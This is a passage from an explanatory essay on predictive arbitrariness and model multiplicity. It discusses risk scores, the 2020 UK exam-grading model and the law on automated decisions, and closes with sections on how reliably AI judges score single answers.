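Results from prisons in Catalonia are more reassuring, at least about how often systems disagree. Staff there have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help judge whether prisoners will return to prison. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built simple scoring systems from records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They selected 78 systems that were within about one percentage point of the best in training and had similar gaps in error rates between groups.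 For the 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen systems agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

The models agree far more than they had to. If *k* of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *k*(*K* − *k*) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error rate, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. Singh and Castillo used this to calculate the lowest possible agreement for any average error rate. Their basic systems were wrong about roughly 35% of people in the test. For 78 models with that error rate, the lowest possible agreement is only 54%.

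Actual agreement was higher because the systems mostly made the same mistakes, even though they gave quite different weights to facts such as education. They disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off between low and high risk. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score, may also have increased agreement.

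The systems could agree and still be wrong. If each system misjudged 35% of people and two of them disagreed on 9%, then both misjudged roughly 30%, so most of the errors would have remained whichever system the prisons chose. For the 30% of people on whom the 78 systems were not unanimous, the choice of system could decide the result.

### When fairness between groups adds arbitrariness

Requiring a model to treat groups equally can leave more acceptable models, and so more disagreement between them. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single cut-off and two groups. Without a fairness requirement, one cut-off is the most accurate, but it produces an average gap of 0.15 between the groups' error rates. If the gap can be at most 0.1, that cut-off is ruled out and two others tie for the best accuracy. Anyone who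 falls between those two passes under one and fails under the other.

Long and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, models that are equally accurate for every group can still give every person conflicting results. For example, if 20 models each make errors on a different 5% of people, one model gets each person wrong while the others get that person right.

Long and colleagues found a milder version of this in data on American high-school students. Ten models that differed only in their random starting numbers mostly agreed about each student. They then adjusted the models to make error rates more equal between groups, which reduced accuracy only slightly. Predictions stayed consistent for about half the students, but for 20% they became comparable to a coin flip. Anyone who looked only at accuracy and group fairness would have seen an improvement.

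How much models disagree about individuals after a fairness adjustment depends on the method used. On 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam, several adjustments cut the gap between groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of them, the models disagreed much more about half of the students, but with a third, the models agreed on 90% of cases. Singh and Castillo's systems also had to meet a fairness requirement, and they agreed about most people.

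Recalibration can also change individual decisions arbitrarily. Cavus tested three standard methods on models for nine sets of credit data. The methods reduced disagreement when the models were badly calibrated. But when the models were already well calibrated, the corrections could fit random noise in the small sample used to make them. Calibration then got worse, and slight shifts in scores near the 50% cut-off changed individual decisions.

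### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues argue that nobody has to accept two good models that disagree about many people. If two models do disagree this much, at least one of them is demonstrably wrong about some large group, which can be identified from the disagreement. Their procedure, Reconcile, requires choosing how large a gap between scores counts as a disagreement (ε) and what share of people the models may disagree about (α).

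1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Divide them into those who get a higher score from model A and those who get a higher score from model B.
3. Measure the actual rate in each of these groups and compare it with each model's average score there.
4. Choose the error with the largest value of group share × gap², and shift that model's scores for the whole group by the gap.
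5. Start again with the corrected model.

Suppose the models' scores differ by more than 10 points for 200 of 1,000 students. For 120 of these students, model A gives the higher scores, averaging 70%, while model B's average 40%. The two averages can't both match the group's pass rate, and 120 students are enough to measure that rate fairly well. If 54 of them pass, the rate is 45%, so on average model A is 25 points too high and model B is 5 points too low. Subtracting 25 points from all 120 of model A's scores lowers its mean squared error across the 1,000 students by 0.12 × 0.25², or 0.0075.

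Every round lowers one model's squared error by at least αε²/16, so the process must end. The final models are at least as accurate as the originals and agree about almost everyone. This is consistent with the studies that found multiplicity, because they compared models of a fixed type, and a reconciled model may no longer belong to that type. For example, a prison service that wanted a short list of points it could explain to inmates might have to add a series of corrections to the list.

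The procedure also needs data that neither model has used. Guaranteeing that the models differ by more than 10 points for at most a fifth of people takes on the order of 100,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Roth and colleagues reasonably call this a small amount, since it does not grow with the complexity of the models. But Ofqual's test covered 83,898 entries for A-level mathematics and only 799 for Italian. In small subjects, two models could keep disagreeing without anyone being able to show which was wrong.

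Agreement does not make the scores true, either. Suppose it is already determined which days will be wet. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of rain every day agree with each other, but the true chance on any given day is 0% or 100%. A third forecaster with better predictions could force both to change their forecasts. Roth and colleagues show that one reserved set of data can settle a very large number of such challenges, and each successful challenge improves the model, so the resulting scores are the best that anyone has managed to defend so far.

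They also imagine a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The guarantee is only that there are few people like him. They suggest sending such cases to experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt, which is practical when cases are rare. But people can get different results even when the models count as agreeing about them. If one model gives a student a 49% chance of passing and the other gives 51%, the models agree under almost any definition, but with a cut-off at 50% the student fails under one and passes under the other.

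## When is it unjust to judge a person by a group's record?

A student comes first in her class, and her teachers expect her to get an A*. But nobody at her school has had an A* in the subject for three years, and this year's students have much the same GCSE results as earlier ones. Under the 2020 model she will probably get an A. That may be a sensible prediction for her school and still be unfair to her. This problem is older than computers, because courts, insurers and employers were already relying on group records.

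### The case for generalising

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended judging people by a group's record, arguing that nobody can avoid it. An airline that retires all pilots at the same age is generalising about older pilots, many of whom could still fly safely. If it tests each pilot's eyesight and reflexes instead, it is still generalising, because it assumes that each pilot will perform as others with similar results have done. An exam is also a generalisation, from a few hours of answers to everything the student knows about the subject.

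Schauer thought the important question was usually whether a generalisation has a sound statistical basis. He didn't think a sound basis was always enough, and he was wary of using race even where it predicts something, partly because people tend to give it too much weight.

He also thought that rules can treat people more equally than discretion. Officials who decide case by case still generalise, but each relies on their own experience and prejudices, which are hard for anyone else to inspect. Ofqual defended standardisation on similar grounds, saying that a grade should not depend on how generous a student's teachers were.

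A school's past results help predict its next ones, so by Schauer's standard the first-ranked student can't complain that the rule was baseless. Her better complaint is about equality. The model treated schools alike, but two students who had done identical work at different schools could get different grades, and students in small classes were still graded at their teachers' discretion. To meet Schauer's standard, a grading system would have to use a rule that predicted better than the practical alternatives and apply it to everyone. It would not need a piece of marked work from every student.

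### Statistics without a link to the person

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example where this reasoning seems to fail. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and the organisers know that only 499 paid. They pick one spectator and sue for the price of a ticket. Civil courts generally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1% chance that this spectator didn't pay. Yet most people think the organisers should lose. The same evidence could be used against everyone there, including the 499 who paid.

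The number of errors doesn't explain this reaction. If the organisers sued all 1,000 spectators, winning every case would mean 499 wrong verdicts, and losing every case would mean 501.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson described a cab causing an accident at night in a town where one company owns six of the ten cabs, all of them red. She argued that a verdict against the company needs evidence with a causal connection to the accident. Testimony that the cab was red has this connection, because the cab's colour helped to cause the testimony. The company's share of the town's cabs does not, since it would have been the same whichever cab was involved.

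David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) developed a related idea in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false, and they connect this to incentives. If courts fined spectators based on attendance figures, buying a ticket would hardly change anyone's chance of a fine, so people would have little reason to buy one.

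The first-ranked student's place in the class is sensitive evidence, because weaker work might have put her second. Her school's record is not sensitive evidence, because it would have been the same whether she deserved an A* or an A, and she couldn't have ranked higher than first by improving her work. The point about incentives has less force in 2020, because students had done most of their work before anybody designed the model. It would be serious in a permanent system, where the best student in a weak school would have no reason to improve.

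Schauer replies to Thomson that all evidence is probabilistic. A witness who identifies colours correctly 70% of the time is a worse guide than a statistic that is right 95% of the time, so a court that insists on the witness will make more mistakes. An examiner's mark likewise depends on what the student wrote, but it leads to a different grade from the senior examiner's in about one case in four. Anyone who agrees with Thomson has to accept some loss of accuracy in order to judge people on their own conduct. In 2020 it was not clear that there would have been any such loss, because the model did worse than exams even with perfect rankings.

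A grading system built on Thomson's principle would need some work from every student and would have to withhold a grade from any student who had none. It could still use national statistics to set grade boundaries, as exam boards do in ordinary years.

### Is an arbitrary decision a wrong in itself?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision, taken alone, usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary if it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims, which is a narrower meaning than depending on the wrong thing. A bank that wants to make money acts arbitrarily if it turns away good customers because of a quirk in its data. A customer who complains about this is in effect claiming that the bank owes it to her to run its business well, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does. If the bank refuses her because of her race,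 it does wrong her, but it would do so even if race predicted repayment.

They take a different view when many institutions rely on the same system. More than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same automated screener for job candidates in 2021. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that anyone is rejected by all ten is about one in ten million. If they use the same system, all ten reject the same 100 people. Each employer's error rate and the total of 1,000 wrong rejections are the same in both cases.

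Creel and Hellman argue that shutting a person out of a whole area of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary system doesn't have one. Even if a system serves employers well, that may not be justification enough. Breaking up a monopoly might not help, because rival systems trained on the same data can misjudge the same people. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness, for instance by choosing among several equally good models for each decision.

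A-level grades are a clear case of one judgment that follows a person everywhere. A student who misses an A* can't get a second opinion by applying to another university, because they all see the same grade. Creel and Hellman's more permissive claim about single decisions hardly applies to exams, because they limit it to fields without set criteria and allow that people may have grounds for complaint if they relied on an announced standard. Ofqual has a statutory duty to see that grades reliably indicate knowledge, and students had worked for most of two years on that understanding. On this view, a grading system could use fairly rough methods, provided that one bad result did not shut a student out of every university. Either a prompt resit or universities that considered other evidence would be enough.

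### Reasons and exceptions

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations because people need them to look after their own interests, both to plan and to challenge mistakes. Creel and Hellman accept that explanations are useful for much the same purposes. For example, a borrower who is told that a bank refused a loan because of a bankruptcy that never happened can correct the record. But they point out that explanations can serve these purposes even if the rule itself doesn't make sense.

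The first-ranked student got an A because earlier students at her school didn't get A*s. That explanation contains no error she could correct and nothing she could use to improve. Publishing the formula would not have helped, because she would still have lacked a reason that had anything to do with her. If students are entitled to such reasons, a grading system must be able to show each of them what in their own work kept them from the next grade. An exam board can do this by returning a marked script.

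Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that when a decision could do serious harm, the burden of proof should fall on the decision-maker, who should begin by presuming that the person is an exception to the rule. The decision-maker may go ahead only after taking enough care to rule this out, and the greater the harm, the more care is needed. Their reason is that every rule based on data suits some people badly, and nobody can identify those people in advance, since anyone who could would have corrected the rule.

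Deciding whether such a judgment is unjust involves asking how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, and how uncertain the result still is. Using more information doesn't always reduce the uncertainty, because fewer past cases will match the person. Some uncertainty remains no matter how much anyone knows. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life as a likely murderer, and say that no amount of data about a newborn could justify confinement. They make a similar point about students, who can always do better than the people they resemble. Treating a prediction as certain "holds students responsible for the performance of previous students".

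A person can claim this right without proving that the decision was mistaken. If a judge passed sentence by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would be correct, but all of them would violate the right. Not having to prove a mistake matters for the 2020 exam grades, because no student could show what she would have got in an exam that never took place.

Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American discrimination law. The person judged first shows that the decision-maker neglected the harm, the uncertainty or relevant information. The decision-maker can answer that doing better would have been too burdensome or hurt others, and the person can rebut that answer by naming a workable alternative. The first-ranked student would have a strong case, because her university place was at stake and the model used almost nothing about her except her rank. She could also name a workable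 alternative, since Tim Oates suggested giving universities the names of outlying students.

It is harder to see how the right would work if everyone used it. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker who is too uncertain should choose the less harmful outcome. Under that rule, Roger Taylor's 1,000 students, who each had an 80% chance of an A, would all get one. Some other applicants would then lose university places, which is also a harm. A grading system could fully respect the right only if it stopped fixing the share of students who get each grade.

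### Two American cases

American judges have been more willing to examine how officials use such scores than to ban them. The Houston school district rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which compare students' progress on tests with a statistical model's prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational for a government to use, because the Constitution allows officials to use imprecise methods. But the court let the teachers go to trial on whether the district had denied them a fair procedure, since teachers who might lose their jobs couldn't check their scores. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

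The Houston teachers' scores were based on their own students' test results, so they were more closely tied to the individual than the first-ranked student's grade was. But the district would not correct one teacher's score after finishing the calculation, because rerunning it could change other teachers' scores. Similarly, in 2020 a school could not move one student up the ranking without moving another down.

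In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a risk score based on group data infringed his right to an individualised sentence. He had been charged in connection with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge consulted a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by a secret method, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

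The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges could consider a score as long as it did not determine the outcome, and it required a written warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. With this warning the court conceded Thomson's point, but it didn't tell judges how much less weight to give the scores as a result. The court also reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information behind his score. Cen and Raghavan object that even if a defendant confirms every fact about himself, the rule may still not fit him.

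American law is much stricter when the harm is extreme. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the character and record of the individual offender. In 2012 it extended similar protection to juveniles facing life without parole.

### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

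A German woman, OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice described credit scoring as placing a person in a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has behaved. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court did not outlaw scoring, and it sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's practice.

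*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. In February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the procedure had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be. Such an explanation would discredit the first-ranked student's grade, because better work of her own would not have changed it, while better results from students who had already left the school might have raised it to an A*.

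The EU's AI Act of 2024 also treats AI systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk, and sets requirements for their accuracy and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, and relaxing Article 22 of the GDPR for contracts. The Act might not have covered the 2020 model because, unlike Article 22, it excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

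### Were the 2020 grades automated decisions?

Article 22 applied in the UK in 2020, but Ofqual (2020) argued in a privacy impact statement that its grades fell outside the article. It said that teachers had decided the teacher grades and the rankings, and that the model did not reorder the candidates. Exam board officers would review the results for each subject and investigate apparent anomalies, and they could refuse to sign off the grades. Ofqual also said that it profiled schools but not individual candidates.

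Ofqual's argument is not very convincing for large classes, because the model gave teachers' grades no weight there and the teachers who ranked the students had no say in which grade each rank received. Checking a subject's results for anomalies is not the same as considering each student's grade, and the first-ranked student's A would not have looked anomalous at a school that never got A*s. On profiling, SCHUFA could equally claim to profile groups of borrowers, but in both cases the result applies to an individual. Ofqual's strongest point is that teachers ranked every student, and this human judgment determined which of two classmates got the higher grade. Ofqual was also plainly right about the smallest classes, where the teacher's grade stood.

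No court ruled on this, because Ofqual withdrew the grades four days after issuing them. Even if Ofqual had lost the argument, the grades would not necessarily have been unlawful. The Data Protection Act 2018 allowed automated decisions that another law authorised, but it gave people a month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision that wasn't solely automated. The exam boards could have faced an enormous number of requests, because so many students had lost grades.

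On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The changes are not retroactive. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically, though tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

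The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explains how it interprets this in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance includes awarding grades among the decisions that may affect people significantly. It says that the human involved must have the authority to change the result and must consider the relevant facts every time. Spot checks are not enough, and a decision is still automated if people only enter the data and the system does the rest.

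By that standard, if the 2020 grading were repeated, the grades in large classes would probably count as automated decisions. Ranking students takes more judgment than ordinary data entry, but the teachers who did it could not change the grades that followed. The exam boards could still use the model, but each student could contest her grade herself, whereas in 2020 she generally needed her school to appeal. It isn't clear how much this would achieve, because a human reviewer with no exam paper would have little to review except the same rankings and school record.

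Other organisations besides Ofqual have relied on a slight human role. The ICO found that many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting decisions when often no human was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Regulations that came into force in May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

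### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

The IB also adjusted its 2020 grades by school, and Norway's data protection authority objected to the very use of school records. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) asked the IB to explain its method after receiving worried letters from graduates and their parents. The IB declined to publish its model and insisted that the model was not an algorithm, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*.

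On 8 August 2020 the authority issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo the grades, as O'Hare and Amparbeng report in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The draft relied on the GDPR's requirements that organisations process personal data fairly and keep it accurate, which apply whether or not a human makes the decision. The University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR* quotes the authority's Tobias Judin, who complained that the IB had confined students to a segment based on their school's history "even though all students are different". The IB had until 21 August to respond, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), and announced its upward revisions four days before that deadline.

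This objection fits the first-ranked student's case better than Article 22 does. If a clerk with full authority to change her grade had considered her case carefully and still given her an A because of her school's history, the decision would not have been automated, but her complaint would be the same. But the principle is hard to limit to 2020. In ordinary coursework moderation, students can also lose marks because their teacher was generous to others. A regulator who insisted that nobody's grade could depend on a school's record would have to explain why this is allowed.

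## Can an AI judge rank systems correctly and still misjudge single answers?

An AI company comparing the answers of two models may need verdicts on thousands of answers, far more than it can pay people to read, so it usually uses an AI judge. The company mainly cares which model is better overall, so wrong verdicts on single answers do little harm as long as they balance out. They matter much more to someone who depends on one verdict, such as a law student who gets a mark for a practice essay from a language model.

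### How an AI judge works

The developer writes a prompt that contains the question, an answer and usually a rubric, which lists what a good answer should cover and how many points each part is worth. The AI judge returns a score, often with a short justification. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 74 questions from Brazilian exams for aspiring judges. Each AI judge received the question, the exam board's official rubric and an answer, and scored the answer from 0 to 10 without being told which model had written it.

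A judge can also compare two answers and choose the better one. These choices can look more decisive than the evidence justifies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) selected 29 pairs of good answers that two OpenAI models had scored almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When asked to choose between the answers, the same models still often picked a clear winner.

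Researchers measure item-level agreement by comparing the judge's verdict on each answer with a human verdict. They measure system-level agreement by averaging the judge's scores for each system and comparing the resulting ranking with a human one.

Many studies have no human verdicts and compare AI judges with one another. Pires and colleagues had four judges rank 23 models, and the rankings had a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical. The task was fairly easy because the models' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97. Among the top five, the margins of error overlapped. The judges also differed in severity. Two gave the top model an average above 7 and the other two gave it less than 6.7, so they would have disagreed about whether it met a pass mark of 7.

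Pires and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness. As a check, they let a model see the rubrics before it answered, and its answers scored 9.96 on average. The judges can evidently recognise an answer that covers every point in the rubric. Catching a subtle legal error in an otherwise complete answer would be a harder test.

### Why a ranking survives random errors

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 2,000 questions, and A's answer is truly better 60% of the time. The judge reverses 30% of verdicts at random. A's share of wins according to the judge is then

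0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

The errors have shrunk A's lead, but winning 54% of 2,000 questions is still very unlikely to be luck. Chance typically moves the result by about 1.1 percentage points, and A is 4 points above half. B would come out ahead in about one in 6,000 such tests. With 100 questions, B would tie or win about one time in four.

Anyone who knows that the judge reverses 30% of verdicts can also recover A's true share:

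(0.54 − 0.3) / (1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.6

The correction is right about the total but does nothing for single verdicts. These are the expected numbers:

| | A's answer is better | B's answer is better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses A | 840 | 240 | 1,080 |
| Judge chooses B | 360 | 560 | 920 |
| Total | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

The correction leaves the judge wrong about the same 600 pairs. To make the verdicts match the corrected total, an official would have to switch 120 of them from B to A. But B is better in 61% of the pairs where the judge chose B, so switching 120 of these at random would fix about 47 verdicts and spoil about 73, raising the number of errors from 600 to 626. The official who failed one of ten identical students also matched a total by making individual decisions less accurate.

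All this depends on the errors affecting A and B equally. Suppose the judge likes long answers and B writes longer ones. It might reverse 40% of the verdicts that A deserves to win and only 15% of those that B deserves to win. It still gets 30% of all verdicts wrong, but now A's share is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42

B looks clearly better, but this ranking is wrong, and more questions would only make it look more certain. The earlier correction makes the problem worse because it changes 42% to 30%.

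### Correcting the total with human verdicts

A small sample of human verdicts can correct this. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the judge's average with the human average on a random sample and shifts the judge's overall result by the difference. In the example with long answers, people would prefer A in about 60% of the sample and the judge in about 42%, so the method adds 18 points. The correction works whatever the reason for the judge's errors, as long as the sample is random and human verdicts are the right standard.

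The method can be written as

estimate = h + w × (j − s)

where *h* is A's share of the human verdicts in the sample, *s* is its share of the judge's verdicts on the same sample, and *j* is its share of the judge's verdicts on all the other pairs. In the original method *w* is 1. Later versions choose *w* from the data, so that a poor judge gets less weight.

The weight makes a large difference. Take 200 pairs with human verdicts and another 2,000 that only the AI judge has seen. The table shows how many human verdicts alone would give an equally precise estimate, if A truly wins 60% and the judge's errors are random:

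| Judge's accuracy | Original method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 149 | 233 |
| 80% | 215 | 294 |
| 90% | 387 | 469 |
| 95% | 648 | 742 |

When the judge is right 70% of the time, the original method is less precise than using the 200 human verdicts alone. With the best weight on the AI verdicts, 2,000 of them improve precision about as much as 33 more human verdicts would, or more than 500 if the judge is right 95% of the time. So the method saves the most human work when the judge already agrees closely with people.

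Correcting an AI judge's scores with a sample of human verdicts fixes only the average the correction was designed for. A company that wants separate results for medical questions needs enough human verdicts on those questions, because a judge can be too generous there and too harsh elsewhere. If the company releases a new model that writes in a different style, the old sample may no longer reflect the judge's errors.

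### Contradictions in single documents

Even without human verdicts, we can tell that a judge has made a mistake if its choices contradict each other. If it prefers summary 1 to summary 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, at least one choice must be wrong, because no ranking of the three fits them all. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in four AI judges' comparisons of summaries. They used 30 documents, each summarized by eight systems, which gives 56 possible groups of three summaries per document.

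When the judges compared the summaries for coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups formed a cycle on average, but 33% to 50% of documents contained at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge's comparisons formed cycles in two thirds of documents.

Part of this contrast arises because each document has 56 groups that could form a cycle. If the cycles of the most consistent judge, a Llama model, had been scattered at random, about 36% of documents would have contained at least one, close to the actual 33%. The result for a small Mistral model is more worrying. On average, 4.1% of its groups formed a cycle. Scattered at random, those cycles would have appeared in about 90% of documents, but half the documents had none. The cycles were concentrated in certain documents, and in the worst one 30% of the groups formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison.

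Removing the cycles did not reliably bring the judges' rankings of the systems closer to human rankings. Most comparisons were already consistent, so there was little to repair at the system level. But on the worst document, the Mistral judge would have been almost useless to someone who needed to know which of two summaries was better.

### Prediction sets as a warning sign

Gupta and Kumar also tried to attach a warning to each score. They took summaries that humans had scored from 1 to 5 and measured the gap between the AI judge's score and the average human score, rounded to a whole number. They then found a distance that covered at least 90% of these gaps. For a new summary, the prediction set contains every score within that distance of the judge's. If the distance is 2 and the judge gives a 5, the set is 3, 4 and 5. If the judge gives a 3, the set is the whole scale, so it doesn't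 narrow down the human score.

The sets contained the human score at least 90% of the time for every judge and criterion, as the method guarantees on average. They included about three of the five possible scores for relevance and almost all five for fluency. The fluency sets were this large partly because nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left judges little to distinguish. A developer who saw this would know not to rely on a single fluency score, even if the averages were reliable.

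The 90% guarantee is an average over all documents, so the sets for some documents can be less reliable. If 80 of 100 documents are easy and their sets always contain the human score, the sets for the other 20 can miss it half the time and overall coverage is still 90%.

The width of a set is also a poor guide to which scores are wrong. The correlation between width and error was 0.58 over all criteria together, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within a single criterion, so much of the overall figure comes from differences between criteria. Gupta and Kumar conclude that width measures how difficult a document is, because different judges tended to give wide sets to the same documents. But under their formula, the width for a given judge and criterion depends only on the score, and sets shrink near the ends of the scale. Two judges that give similar scores will therefore tend to have similar widths,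 even if neither has detected any difficulty.

### Asking the same judge again

Another way to test a single verdict is to repeat the question. Yagubyan had each of the two OpenAI judges compare all 29 pairs 50 times, randomizing the order of the answers. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The verdict never changed for about a third of the pairs, but for 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

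These pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are now old. Yagubyan expects judges to be more consistent when one answer is clearly better. Still, close pairs are common in comparisons between two good models, and users need a judge's help most with those pairs.

In this test, a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs. But that majority may still be wrong. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 76% of pairs, and in a smaller test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority in a quarter of cases.

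In the example with systems A and B, if the judge's errors are independent from run to run, taking the majority vote of 11 runs would cut its error rate from 30% to about 8%. If it instead misjudges the same 600 pairs on every run, the vote will be unanimous and wrong on all 600, and the error rate will stay at 30%.

### Adding more judges

Different judges can catch each other's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made by giving five small open models two kinds of prompt each, on 1,133 pairs of answers with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 would mean that they erred independently. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

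10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

This figure describes how precisely the panel measures an average. It doesn't mean that the panel gets the same share of single verdicts right as 3.5 independent judges would.

More capable judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right about 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. Adding other leading models and five weaker ones raised the panel to the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5%) because the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges' errors.

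Errors that judges share can also mislead a company about whole systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the preferred answers did significantly better than the rejected ones. For one type of question, 28% of the samples gave a significant result when every judge's vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair counted once. On mathematics questions this happened in at most 2% of samples. The preferred answers in this experiment were better according to the labels, so the conclusion was true, but counting every vote separately overstated the confidence in it. The same mistake could make one of two equally good systems appear better.

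A high rate of agreement can also mean very little when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. If two judges each call 99% of answers safe at random, they will agree 98% of the time. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges to assess the same answers in six languages. On advice in fields such as finance, one judge gave the same safety verdict in different languages 98.7% of the time, but its agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. The 98.7% is therefore no evidence that the judge can pick out the rare unsafe answer. The 0.09 doesn't prove that the judge is poor, because chance-corrected measures are unreliable when one verdict dominates.

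Judges sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while other judges rated most of it safe. Averaging their verdicts would not show which standard the developer wanted.

### Can a panel identify its own risky verdicts?

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a score that estimates, without human labels, how risky each panel verdict is. The score combines how evenly the panel is split, how poorly each judge's confidence matches what the other judges' answers predict, and, where the data allow, how much the verdict shifts when the order of the answers or the rubric changes.

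The score does separate better verdicts from worse ones. The table shows the panel's error rate over all test items and in the half with the lowest risk scores, along with the rate this implies for the other half:

| Test | All items | Lower-risk half | Higher-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences between chatbots | 34% | 20% | 49% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 23% | 6% | 40% |
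| Spotting invented facts | 19% | 8% | 31% |

In the half of the chatbot comparisons that the new score rated riskier, the panel of 17 judges did about as well as chance, so the score is useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check. In the half rated safer, one verdict in five still differed from the human one. With a simpler measure of disagreement within the panel, that rate was 22%, so the new score's advantage there is modest. The new score has the most trouble with an error that every judge makes confidently in every version of the prompt, because the panel's behaviour then shows little sign of the error.

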